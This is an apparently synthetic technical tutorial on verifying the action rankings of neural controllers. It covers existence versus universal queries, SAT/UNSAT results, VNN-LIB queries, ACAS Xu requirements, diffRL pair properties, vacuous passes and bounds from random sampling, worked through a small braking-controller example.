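# Checking a neural controller's action preferences: finding one violating state versus proving there is none

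## Neural controllers, action rankings and the two questions

A neural controller is a trained neural network that picks actions for a machine. For each decision, it receives a list of numbers called the state, such as a car's speed and its distance to the obstacle ahead. It then computes a score for every available action, and the machine normally takes the action with the best score. People who build or certify such systems often know how some actions should rank. For example, braking should rank above holding speed when the car is close to an obstacle.

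The next question is whether the controller gets this ranking wrong in any state of a given set, or whether it gets the ranking right in every state of that set. A yes to either question is a no to the other, but the work needed to establish each answer differs greatly. A single violating state is enough to show that the ranking fails, whereas proving that it holds throughout an infinite set takes more than checking any finite number of states. Neural network verification deals with both questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) defines the field's methods as those that either guarantee a property over an infinite set of inputs or find a counterexample.

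### From scores to actions

Many neural controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The research literature usually calls the resulting controller a policy. In one standard design, the deep Q-network, the network takes the state as input and returns, for each action, an estimate of the total reward that should follow if the machine takes that action now. A "greedy" controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Other networks return a probability for each action, which also ranks the actions, or return a braking or steering command directly, which leaves no scores to compare.

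In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Chae, Kang and colleagues trained a deep Q-network to brake for a pedestrian crossing an urban road. Its state consists of the pedestrian's relative position and the vehicle's speed, and it chooses among no, weak, medium and strong braking. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a braking system built on the same type of network.

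ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the controller that verification researchers have studied most closely. It began as a table of scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or a strong turn to either side. The table covered 120 million states and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of the space. Their results show why rankings are worth checking: a network can approximate the scores well and still put the actions in the wrong order. In many states the best and second-best scores are so close that a small error in either can swap them. A network trained in the ordinary way, to minimise the squared error of its scores, matched the table's turning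 advisories only 72–74% of the time. Penalising errors more heavily when they pushed the best advisory down or the others up raised the figure to 90–94%.

In Julian and colleagues' table, the highest score marks the best advisory, but in the ACAS Xu networks that *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) analysed, the lowest score does. Anyone who takes a requirement from one to the other has to reverse the inequality.

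### Region, ordering and margin

A preference ordering is a required ranking of actions, such as "braking above holding speed". The word "preference" can mislead, because the people who specify the controller set the ordering. They want to find out whether the network's scores agree with it.

Such a requirement seldom makes sense in every state. A car whose controller had to prefer braking even on an empty road would never reach its destination. The ordering therefore comes with a region, the set of states over which it must hold, usually given as a range for each input. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right. The region contains every state that bounded sensor noise could produce when an obstacle stands directly ahead, and within it "forward" must never rank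 highest. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds its regions from collisions. It takes the state just before a simulated robot hit something and widens each of that state's seven numbers into an interval of width 0.05.

What remains is to measure how well a state complies. With higher scores better, the margin m(x) at a state x is the score of the action that should rank higher minus the score of the action that should rank lower. A positive margin means that the order is right, and a negative one is a violation. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so it keeps only the part of the scores that decides the order of the two actions. (A ranking of more than two actions needs more than one margin.)

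A controller small enough to work out by hand shows how this goes. Its state has two numbers, the car's speed s and the gap g to the obstacle ahead, and the region is an alert zone in which braking must rank above holding speed. Both numbers are on a scale from 0, the lowest value in the zone, to 1, the highest. The region X is then a square: all pairs (s, g) with s and g between 0 and 1. The network uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a very common building block that passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its two scores are

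brake(s, g) = 0.6 + ReLU(s + g − 1)

hold(s, g) = ReLU(s − g)

and the margin is their difference:

m(s, g) = 0.6 + ReLU(s + g − 1) − ReLU(s − g)

In the middle of the zone, at (0.5, 0.5), s + g − 1 and s − g are both 0. Braking scores 0.6 and holding speed scores 0, so the margin is 0.6, as required. Braking matters most at (1, 0), where the car is at its highest speed and smallest gap. There, s + g − 1 is still 0 but s − g is 1, so braking scores 0.6 and holding speed scores 1. The margin is −0.4, so the car holds its speed if these are the only two actions.

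This network has two ReLU units. Each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues checked has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Those networks are too large for anyone to find their bad states by looking at the formula.

### The two queries

The universal query is whether the ordering holds at every state in the region. In symbols, the claim under test is

∀x ∈ X: m(x) ≥ 0

or "for all x in X, m(x) is at least 0". The existence query is whether the region contains at least one state that violates the ordering:

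∃x ∈ X: m(x) < 0

or "there is an x in X with m(x) below 0". A concrete state that answers the existence query with yes is a witness. Most papers call it a counterexample, because it refutes the universal claim. In the alert zone, (1, 0) is one.

Each claim is the negation of the other. If not all states comply, then at least one does not, and a state fails to comply exactly when its margin is below 0. This equivalence requires the two queries to cover the same region and to split the possible margins without gap or overlap. At (1, 0.2), for example, both scores are 0.8, so the margin is exactly 0, and this tie complies under the queries as written above. If the existence query used "m(x) ≤ 0" instead and the universal query stayed the same, the tie would both comply with the ordering and count as a violation of it, so the two queries would no longer be opposites.

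Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the same two questions for output properties in general and add that verifiers work on the existence question. Even a user who wants a guarantee for the whole region gives the software a description of a violation and hopes that it finds none.

### SAT and UNSAT

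This habit explains the terms verifiers use to report results. The user supplies a set of conditions, which in the running example is "s and g lie between 0 and 1, and m(s, g) is below 0". SAT, short for satisfiable, means that some state meets all of them at once, so the verifier has found a witness. UNSAT, for unsatisfiable, means that no state does, which proves the ordering for the whole region. Newcomers regularly read these results backwards because "satisfiable" sounds like good news, but the conditions describe a violation.

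| Answer | Is there a violating state? | Does the ordering hold throughout the region? |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Yes, and the verifier returns one | No |
| UNSAT | No | Yes |
| Unknown, or out of time | Open | Open |

The standard file format for such queries, VNN-LIB, follows the same convention. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists this as a weakness of the format, because users must negate a universal claim by hand before they can prove it. The new version of the format keeps the convention but defines it precisely. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as satisfiable if some assignment of values to the network's inputs makes every stated condition true, and a solver must either return such an assignment or conclude that there is none.

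Katz and colleagues obtained both kinds of answer on the ACAS Xu networks. One ranking requirement was that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruding aircraft is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks they tested for it, 35 gave SAT, each with an input that breaks the rule (the researchers later accepted this behaviour), and one gave UNSAT. Another requirement forbade "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, and the result was UNSAT for all 42 networks tested. Both answers are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning verifier returned 1,182 SAT and 1,982 UNSAT answers on the main set of problems.

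A verifier is complete if it always reaches SAT or UNSAT, given enough time, and sound if it never declares a false property proved. A single run of a sound and complete verifier therefore settles both questions. Incomplete verifiers may return "unknown", and complete ones can run out of time in practice. Katz and colleagues checked 45 networks against their first requirement, an upper limit on one score. They proved it for 41, but the other four runs timed out, leaving both questions open for those networks.

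### Why one answer is cheaper than the other

The two answers need very different evidence, even though they are logically symmetric. Naming the state (1, 0) is enough to convince a sceptic that the alert zone contains a violation, because the sceptic can run the controller on that state and compare two scores. The competition's rules make use of this simple check. When one tool reports a violation and another reports a proof, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports the violation, and the organisers test its counterexample by running the network on it.

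No single state can prove a "no", because the square contains infinitely many states and every one of them has to comply. If a tester tries (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), the margins are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.6, all well above zero, yet the universal claim is false. Larger samples make such an oversight less likely but don't rule it out. Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to prove that the networks contain no faulty behaviour. A neural car controller in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) had no crashes in 1,000 simulated starts. Verification then found 11,059 regions with counterexamples, and simulations from representative states in those regions produced 4,852 crashes under the default traffic model.

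Trying every state does work when the region is a finite list. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares networks for two simplified collision avoidance systems with the original tables at every grid point. The best network designs reproduced at least 97% of the data. A lookup table stores the inputs that the network gets wrong, so the two together give the correct advisory on the entire grid. The paper distinguishes this point-by-point check from earlier work that certified agreement over continuous regions. Real sensor readings generally fall between the grid points, where checking the grid proves nothing about the network.

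A SAT answer, for its part, is easy to overread. It establishes that not every state in the region complies. That is far weaker than saying that every state violates the ordering, which in symbols would be

∀x ∈ X: m(x) < 0

This last claim is false for the alert zone, since (0.5, 0.5) complies. Another existence query can test the claim by reversing the condition and looking for a state with m(x) ≥ 0. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a small network whose output must not fall below 0 but is −5 at the input (1, 0). After a SAT answer, the method searches for an input that complies. If there is none, the whole region violates the requirement. If there is one, the region is mixed, and the method cuts it in two and repeats the procedure on each half. This eventually yields the violation rate, the share of the region in which the requirement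 fails.

Even specialists can blur this distinction. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues present two definitions of a violation as alternative formulations of one problem, but the two are not equivalent. Under the first, a controller violates a requirement if at least one state in the region leads to an unsafe output. Under the second, it does so only if the entire reachable set, meaning all the outputs the network can produce from the region, lies inside the unsafe set. The braking controller violates its ordering under the first definition because of the state (1, 0), but not under the second, because it ranks braking first at (0.5, 0.5). Landers and Doryab instead say that the requirement fails if the reachable set is not wholly inside the allowed set. When the reachable set is computed exactly, this test agrees with the existence query.

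## Writing a preference ordering as a query

Before a verifier can check a requirement such as "the car should prefer braking near an obstacle", someone has to write it as inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. Choices that look minor can change what is checked. The writer has to decide whether the requirement concerns the whole ranking of actions or only the action the car takes, whether it applies to each state separately or compares two states, whether a tie is a violation, and which states it covers.

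### Top choice or full ranking

The braking controller has two actions, so one margin determines their order. Suppose it also had a third action, accelerating, with a constant score of 0.2, and was required to rank braking above holding speed and holding speed above accelerating. This ranking takes two margins, brake − hold and hold − accelerate, because together they imply the order of braking and accelerating. In general, ranking n actions takes n − 1 comparisons between adjacent actions, so a full ranking of the five ACAS Xu advisories takes four comparisons rather than ten.

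A state complies only if all these margins are at least 0. One negative margin is enough for a violation, so "or" connects the comparisons in the existence query:

∃x ∈ X: m₁(x) < 0 or m₂(x) < 0 or … or mₙ₋₁(x) < 0

The user can check the ranking with a single query or with n − 1 separate ones. With separate queries, one SAT result refutes the ranking, and proving it requires every query to return UNSAT.

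In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query language that Roy and colleagues define, the query for three actions looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (or (< Y[0] Y[1]) (< Y[1] Y[2])))
```

X contains the speed and the gap, and Y contains the scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating. A query's assertions must all be true at once, so the "or" has to go inside a single assertion. If the user wrote the last two comparisons as separate assertions, the verifier would search for a state that violates both. No such state exists, because holding speed would have to score above braking, which never scores less than 0.6, and below accelerating, which scores 0.2. The verifier would correctly return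 UNSAT, even though each comparison fails somewhere in the zone.

The second comparison fails at (0.5, 0.5), for example, where braking scores 0.6, accelerating 0.2 and holding speed 0. The lower two actions are in the wrong order, but the car still brakes, as it should. If only the action taken matters, the query can instead require that braking has the best score. This also takes n − 1 comparisons, but each one compares braking with a different action, and all of them hold at (0.5, 0.5). The lower ranks matter if the machine may have to use its second-ranked action, for example because a fault has ruled out the first.

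### The ACAS Xu requirements

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements for the ACAS Xu networks. Nine of them concern the ranking of the five advisories, and a single state is enough to violate any of these nine. The lowest score marks the best advisory. Under one of the nine, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. This only keeps the advisory out of last place, so a network that ranks it fourth out of five, and therefore advises a turn, still complies.

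The table gives the violation that the verifier has to look for in five of the nine cases, leaving ties aside.

| Situation | Requirement | A state violates it if |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Never rank "clear of conflict" last | "clear of conflict" has the highest score |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never advise "clear of conflict" | "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |
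| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise "strong right" | another advisory scores lower than "strong right" |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | "strong left" or "strong right" has the lowest score |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | Advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | one of the other three scores lower than both |

An advisory has the lowest score only if it scores below all four others. To violate the ban on "clear of conflict", a state must therefore satisfy four inequalities at once, so the query joins them with "and". A state violates the requirement for "strong right" if any other advisory scores lower, so that query joins its four inequalities with "or". Researchers still use these networks to compare verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists results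 for dozens of ACAS Xu problems.

### Requirements that compare two states

Some expectations concern how a controller's behaviour changes from one state to another. An engineer might require that the preference for braking never weakens when the car goes faster and the gap stays the same. This is a monotonicity requirement, and it takes a pair of states to violate it. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) defines a counterexample as a pair of inputs in which the second has the same or a higher value for one input number, the same values for all the others, and a lower output.

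The states (0, 0) and (0.5, 0) are such a pair for the braking controller. From the first to the second, the speed rises and the gap stays at its minimum, but the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Braking ranks first in both states, so each satisfies the ordering, but together they violate monotonicity. Conversely, a controller that scored braking at 0 and holding speed at 1 in every state would be monotonic but would violate the ordering everywhere.

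Robustness, the other common requirement on pairs, means that a small change in the state should not change the action, or should not change it much. Katz and colleagues distinguish a local and a global form. In the local form, the user fixes one state and the verifier searches for a nearby state that leads to a different advisory. Only one state is unknown, so an ordinary single-state query is enough. In the global form, both states are unknown, so the verifier must search the whole input space using two side-by-side copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU units. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

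*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the first version of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, so users needed special tooling to compare two runs. According to Roy and colleagues, users merged two copies of the network into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a line with the keyword "equal-to" declares a second copy of the same network. The verifier can then apply results about one copy to the other.

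Outside control, regulators impose monotonicity in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers apply. The paper adds that the two requirements still have different meanings.

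### From a pair requirement to existence queries

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil et al., 2026) presents diffRL, a framework that turns requirements on pairs of states into existence queries for standard verifiers. The paper applies it to controllers whose actions have a natural order. Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for the next segment of a streamed video. CMARS decides how many units of radio capacity a group of mobile users receives, choosing from either 15 or 30 possible allocations.

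All their requirements have the same form. For every state x in the region and every allowed shift s,

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

where π(x) is the action that the controller chooses at x, f measures the change of action, and d is the tolerance. For robustness, every input may shift by up to a small amount ε in either direction, and f is the absolute difference between the two actions. For monotonicity only selected inputs may shift, in one direction. If more bandwidth should never lead to a lower bitrate, f has to measure the drop, π(x) − π(x + s). (The paper prints this difference the other way round, which would limit rises instead of drops, but the pairs it goes on to forbid are drops.)

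The framework then works in four steps:

1. It sets up two copies of the network. The first receives a state x from the region, the second receives x + s.
2. It lists the forbidden pairs of actions, meaning every pair (i, j) that breaks the requirement if the first copy chooses i and the second chooses j.
3. For each forbidden pair it writes one existence query: are there an x and an s such that i has the top score in the first copy and j has the top score in the second?
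4. It combines the answers. If any query is SAT, the requirement fails, and x and x + s are the witness. If all are UNSAT, the requirement holds. If none is SAT but some time out, the question stays open.

Each forbidden pair of actions needs its own query because verifiers do not natively support the operation "pick the action with the highest score". A query fixes the winning action in each copy of the network, so only linear inequalities between scores remain. The requirement fails exactly when at least one forbidden pair is feasible.

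For the braking car, the list has one entry: when the speed rises, the car must not go from braking to holding speed. If the speed may rise by up to 0.2, the states (0.5, 0) and (0.7, 0) are a witness, with margins of 0.1 and −0.1. The earlier pair, (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), is no longer a witness even if larger shifts are allowed, because the car brakes in both states. Here, too, a requirement on the chosen action is more lenient than one on the scores.

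### "More than d" or "at least d"

How many forbidden pairs are there? With M actions in order, M − k pairs are drops of exactly k levels. If every drop of d levels or more is forbidden, the total is

(M − d) + (M − d − 1) + … + 1 = (M − d)(M − d + 1)/2

Zangooei and colleagues set d = 3 for Pensieve's six bitrates, d = 8 for the CMARS controllers with 15 allocations and d = 16 for those with 30. They report 6, 28 and 105 queries respectively for each monotonicity requirement, matching the formula. Robustness takes twice as many queries because it forbids rises as well as drops.

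These counts do not match the requirement as written. The condition f ≤ d forbids only changes larger than d, which would leave 3, 21 and 91 pairs. The list for Pensieve includes the drop from 720p to 240p, which is exactly three levels and so permitted by the requirement. The six queries therefore test a tolerance of two levels, although the stated tolerance is three.

If no pair of states produces a change of d or more, then none produces a change of more than d, so a proof for the longer list also covers the requirement as written. But a witness for the longer list may still satisfy that requirement, because its change could be exactly d.

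In one of the paper's witnesses, a small shift in the inputs to a CMARS controller with 15 allocations moves the choice from 9 units to 1. This change of 8 exactly equals the tolerance, so it is a violation if the rule is "at least 8" and compliant if the rule is "at most 8 is allowed". The score for 9 units falls from 0.705 to −0.018, which Zangooei and colleagues describe as "a substantial change in the model's preference ordering". Their queries constrain only which allocation ranks first in each copy, so the others can be in any order.

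Another witness is a violation on either reading. In a controller with 30 allocations, a shift of 0.001 in inputs that range from 0 to 1 changes the choice from 3 units to 29. The state is unremarkable, with little traffic, few active devices and no recent breach of the service agreement.

### Ties and tolerances

The same problem arises in the comparison of scores. In diffRL's queries, an action has the top score if no other action scores higher, so tied actions can both have the top score. A forbidden pair can then be feasible solely because of a tie that the deployed software would break in favour of the harmless action. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, 2021) states that its encoding of "this output is the maximum" resolves ties in favour of that output. Whoever writes the query should check how the deployed controller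 breaks ties and, if the encoding differs, look at the margins of any witness to see whether it depends on a tie.

The wording of a requirement often leaves unclear whether a tie violates it. For example, one ACAS Xu requirement is that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be "maximal", which could either allow or forbid a tie with another advisory for the highest score. *SpecRepair* (2021) writes this requirement as y₁ ≤ max(y₂, …, y₅), where y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict", so a tie complies. With "<" in place of "≤", a tie would be a violation.

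A boundary value can also be a real violation. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) examined a variant of Aurora, a controller that adjusts how fast a computer sends data over the internet. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative output lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. They required the controller to lower the rate under heavy packet loss, so any output of 0 or more was a violation. The verifier returned a state in which the output was exactly 0. This state would have complied if they had only required the controller not to raise the rate.

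The user can make a requirement stricter by adding a tolerance to the margin. Requiring m(x) ≥ 0.1 instead of m(x) ≥ 0 means that braking must score at least 0.1 higher than the alternative, and the query searches for a state with m(x) < 0.1. The state (0.55, 0) has a margin of 0.05, which satisfies the original requirement but violates the stricter one. The meaning of 0.1 depends on the scores. In a deep Q-network, it is a difference in expected reward. Many other controllers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the ranking, so Dethise and colleagues leave it out of the query and compare the raw scores. The margin between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a margin of 0.1 makes the first action about 1.1 times as likely as the second.

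Robustness requirements usually need a tolerance in the other direction, to permit some change. If scores vary continuously and the controller uses more than one action in a connected region, the chosen action must change somewhere in that region, and some states arbitrarily close together will get different actions. With the gap at its minimum, the braking car switches at a speed of 0.6, so (0.599, 0) and (0.601, 0) get different actions. A global rule that nearby states must get the same action would therefore fail for every such controller. Allowing the action to change by a few levels avoids this, provided the actions have a meaningful order.

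Aurora's network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the software draws the adjustment at random from that distribution, so there are no separate actions to rank. For this controller, Zangooei and colleagues set the tolerance around zero. A violation requires a mean of at least 0.25 in one state and at most −0.25 in another. With a standard deviation of 0.5, two independent draws then have at least a 48% chance of going up in the first state and down in the second (the paper gives about 40%).

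Rounding also matters near a tie. Deployed networks compute with limited-precision floating-point numbers, but many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers. In VNN-LIB 2.0 the user has to choose between the two. The word "real" in the query for the braking car lets the verifier reason with exact numbers, but its answer may then be wrong for the deployed network.

### Drawing the region

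The narrowest region is a single state with a small neighbourhood. Katz and colleagues checked local robustness at five states of one ACAS Xu network. For the first state, the verifier found a state within a distance of 0.05 that changed the advisory and proved that none exists within 0.025. Dethise and colleagues ran a similar check on Pensieve. To change the chosen bitrate, an attacker able to alter every input had to shift each by up to 8.1% of its range in one state and up to 4.2% in another.

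Results of this kind do not carry over to a third state. Zangooei and colleagues call such requirements point properties and object that someone has to know which points to check. In image recognition, a labelled data set supplies candidates, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct actions. Zangooei and colleagues therefore let the state range over a whole operating region.

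To define a region, the user has to translate words into numbers. In the ACAS Xu requirement, "directly ahead and approaching" means a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a nearly opposite heading, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. A proof for this region does not cover an intruder 1,400 feet away. Eliyahu and colleagues took "close to the minimum latency" to mean at most 1% above it, and they call their choice of constants "fairly ad hoc". They suggest repeating a query with different constants to find where the answer changes.

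Some regions cannot be described by a single range for each input. One ACAS Xu requirement covers distant intruders that are not roughly ahead, with bearings from 0.7 to π radians on one side and from −π to −0.7 on the other. The user can join the two ranges with an "or" in one query or run a separate query for each side.

A box of ranges can also contain states that never occur. Pensieve receives the previous bitrate as a number, so without further conditions a verifier may return a witness with a bitrate that does not exist. Dethise and colleagues restrict such inputs to their possible values and give others natural limits, such as the maximum size of the video buffer. Their tool can infer these limits from training data, but the inferred limits exclude states absent from the data, where a trained controller is especially likely to go wrong. Dependencies between inputs are harder to express.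 Many verifiers cannot represent how Pensieve's past throughputs and download times depend on each other, so Eliyahu and colleagues kept one of the two fixed.

If the region is too wide, a proof still covers the states that matter, but a witness may be an impossible state. A proof over too narrow a region may miss states that matter, though any witness found there is still a real violation of the requirement. Zangooei and colleagues prefer to start wide and then tighten the bounds to exclude irrelevant witnesses. In diffRL the bounds apply only to x, so the second state, x + s, can lie slightly outside the region.

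Percentages of coverage need care when a controller has many inputs. Zangooei and colleagues checked Aurora, which has nine inputs in their version, on the middle 70% of each input's range. That sounds like most of the input space, but the shares multiply:

0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

The region contains about 4% of the volume. To include half of it, the queries would have to cover about 93% of each range. The missing part also contains every state with an extreme value in any input. All three Aurora requirements held on the middle 70%, and all three failed on the full ranges. (Volume is not frequency, however, and a system may spend most of its time in the middle.)

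### Empty passes

A system can satisfy a requirement only because the situation the requirement covers never arises, which makes the result worthless. The standard example in hardware and software verification is the rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request, which a system satisfies if it never receives a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) cites IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications passed this way in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that the cause was always a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

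A neural controller can easily pass a check vacuously. Zangooei and colleagues note that a network that outputs the same action in every state may trivially satisfy monotonicity and robustness. Similarly, a car that always brakes satisfies the ordering in the alert zone. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. If a controller with six actions never chooses the top two, every forbidden pair that involves them is infeasible, and the resulting UNSAT answers show nothing about how well the controller handles those actions.

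To remedy this, the user can run another set of existence queries, one for each intended action, to check whether the region, or the wider operating range, contains a state in which that action has the best score. SAT is the desired result here, and the witness is an example of the controller using the action. The region needs a similar check. If two of its conditions contradict each other, for instance because someone has swapped a lower and an upper limit, it contains no states and every ordering holds on it. The user can detect this by running the query with only the conditions on the state, which should give SAT.

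Dethise and colleagues ran a query of this kind on Pensieve, which others had noticed rarely chose 1,200 kilobits per second in recorded runs. They looked for a state in which this bitrate had the best score, under conditions that should favour it: a constant measured throughput of 1,200, the same bitrate for the previous segment and an ordinary amount of video in the buffer. The verifier proved that no such state exists. They then dropped conditions one by one, and the result still held when only the last four throughput measurements were fixed at 1,200. Pensieve does sometimes play video at that bitrate, but only because the original version picks its action at random according to the probabilities. A version that always takes the top-ranked action would never use it under these conditions, so any rule about how it uses that bitrate there would pass.

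## Searching for a violating state by sampling and optimisation

Once the query is written, searching for a witness is the next step that takes the least compute, and finding one makes a proof attempt unnecessary. Verifiers have this step built in. The widely used α,β-CROWN, for example, starts with a gradient-based search and moves on to branch and bound, its proof method, only if the search fails. In the experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) on four sets of image-classification problems, the search alone solved every SAT instance. In *Veriphi* (2026), searching first cut the average time per image from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds on 512 images of handwritten digits. The search found counterexamples for 40% of the images, which then needed no proof. Skipping the proof for a random 40% would have cut the average only to about 0.8 seconds, so either the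 images with counterexamples were slower to verify than the rest, or the two set-ups also differed in some other way.

The case for searching before verifying is just as strong in control. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, train networks that mark the states from which a system can stay safe. Verifying a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours, and each verifier run returns only one counterexample, although a freshly trained network has many. They therefore search for counterexamples in batches, retrain the network on them, and run the verifier only when the search finds hardly any more.

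### Random sampling

The simplest search draws every input at random from its range, computes the margin, and repeats until the margin is negative or the budget runs out. For the braking controller, each draw picks s and g independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so its chance of hitting a violation equals the violation rate. This network is small enough that we can calculate the rate exactly. Where s + g is below 1, the margin is negative if s − g exceeds 0.6, and these states form a triangle of area 0.04. Where s + g is 1 or more, the margin is negative if g is below 0.2, and these states form a triangle of area 0.02. The violation rate is therefore 6%.

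If a share p of the sampled distribution violates the ordering, one draw misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 6% and n = 50, this is about 4.5%, so roughly one tester in 22 would check 50 random states of this controller and find nothing wrong. For p = 0.05%, 50 draws find no violating state about 97.5% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance of finding one takes about 6,000 draws. On average, the first violating state appears after 1/p draws, which is about 17 for p = 6% and 2,000 for p = 0.05%.

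Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, provide data to compare with this formula. They trained controllers for four standard simulated tasks and kept versions that failed fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. Each test puts the controller in a starting situation and lets it act on its own until it succeeds or fails. The table compares 1/p, the predicted number of tests up to the first failure, with the average observed over 20 repetitions.

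| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Predicted tests to first failure | Measured, random testing | Measured, Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 226 | 442 | 492 | 63 |
| Land a spacecraft | 164 | 610 | 533 | 70 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177 | 444 |
| Keep a humanoid robot walking | 112 | 893 | 1,261 | 525 |

The standard deviation of the waiting time for a first failure is about equal to its mean, so it is not unusual for an average over 20 repetitions to be off by 20% or more. The humanoid figure is 41% too high, which is within two standard errors.

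The last column shows how much a good guess about where the failures lie helps the search. Prior Random Testing, which Lin and colleagues propose, places each new test in a large gap between earlier ones and gives priority to the situations that the tester expects to be hardest. For the cart, these are starts at the edge of the allowed range, with the cart already moving. For the car in the valley, the failures were not exactly where the testers expected, but the method still needed only a fifth as many tests as random sampling.

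The same trick works on the braking controller, whose violations all have a gap g below 0.2. A tester who suspects this and samples only that strip raises p from 6% to 30%. Nine draws from the strip then have about the same chance of including a violation as 50 draws from the whole square.

### What a failed search says

Suppose that n independent draws have produced no violation. To see which values of p are still plausible, set the probability of this outcome to 5%:

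(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The probability of n misses in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. A larger p would make n misses less than 5% likely, so zero hits in n draws bound p by about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 6,000 draws without a hit, the bound is 0.05%. The neural car controller that later failed verification had no crashes in 1,000 simulated starts, so by the same bound its crash rate could be as high as 0.3%.

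The bound stays above zero for every n, and by construction it is wrong in up to 5% of cases. For example, p is 6% in the alert zone, but a tester who happened to draw 50 compliant states there would conclude that it is below 5.8%.

It applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If the test states come from recorded drives in which the gap never fell below 0.2, then p is 0 for that distribution, and a million samples without a violation give no information about the strip where the controller fails. The draws also have to be independent. Successive states of one simulated drive are very similar, so 6,000 states from ten drives may give little more information than ten independent samples.

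The margin of a ReLU network changes continuously, so if a state has a negative margin, nearby states do too. Violations in a box-shaped region therefore always occupy some volume, and uniform sampling will eventually find one. But that volume can be arbitrarily small, and there is no way to tell from the samples when to stop.

### Turning samples into a guarantee

Samples can support a claim about every state if we know something about the states between them. The usual assumption is a limit on how fast the margin can change, called a Lipschitz bound. In the braking controller, changing each input by at most r changes the margin by at most 2r. A sample with a margin of 0.6 therefore proves the ordering for every state whose speed and gap are both within 0.3 of the sample's.

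With this bound, two samples are enough to prove the ordering for the upper half of the alert zone, where g is at least 0.5. The margin is 0.6 at (0.25, 0.75) and 1.1 at (0.75, 0.75). Each sample must cover a square that extends 0.25 in every direction, and both margins are large enough to guarantee the ordering to a distance of at least 0.3.

The number of samples needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. Suppose the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere in a region whose inputs range from 0 to 1, and the bound is again 2. Each sample then covers a box with sides of at least 0.1, so a full grid needs 10 samples per input. That is 100 samples for two inputs, 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and a billion for the nine of Aurora. If the margin is 0 anywhere in the region, no finite grid is enough, because the boxes shrink to nothing as the samples approach that point.

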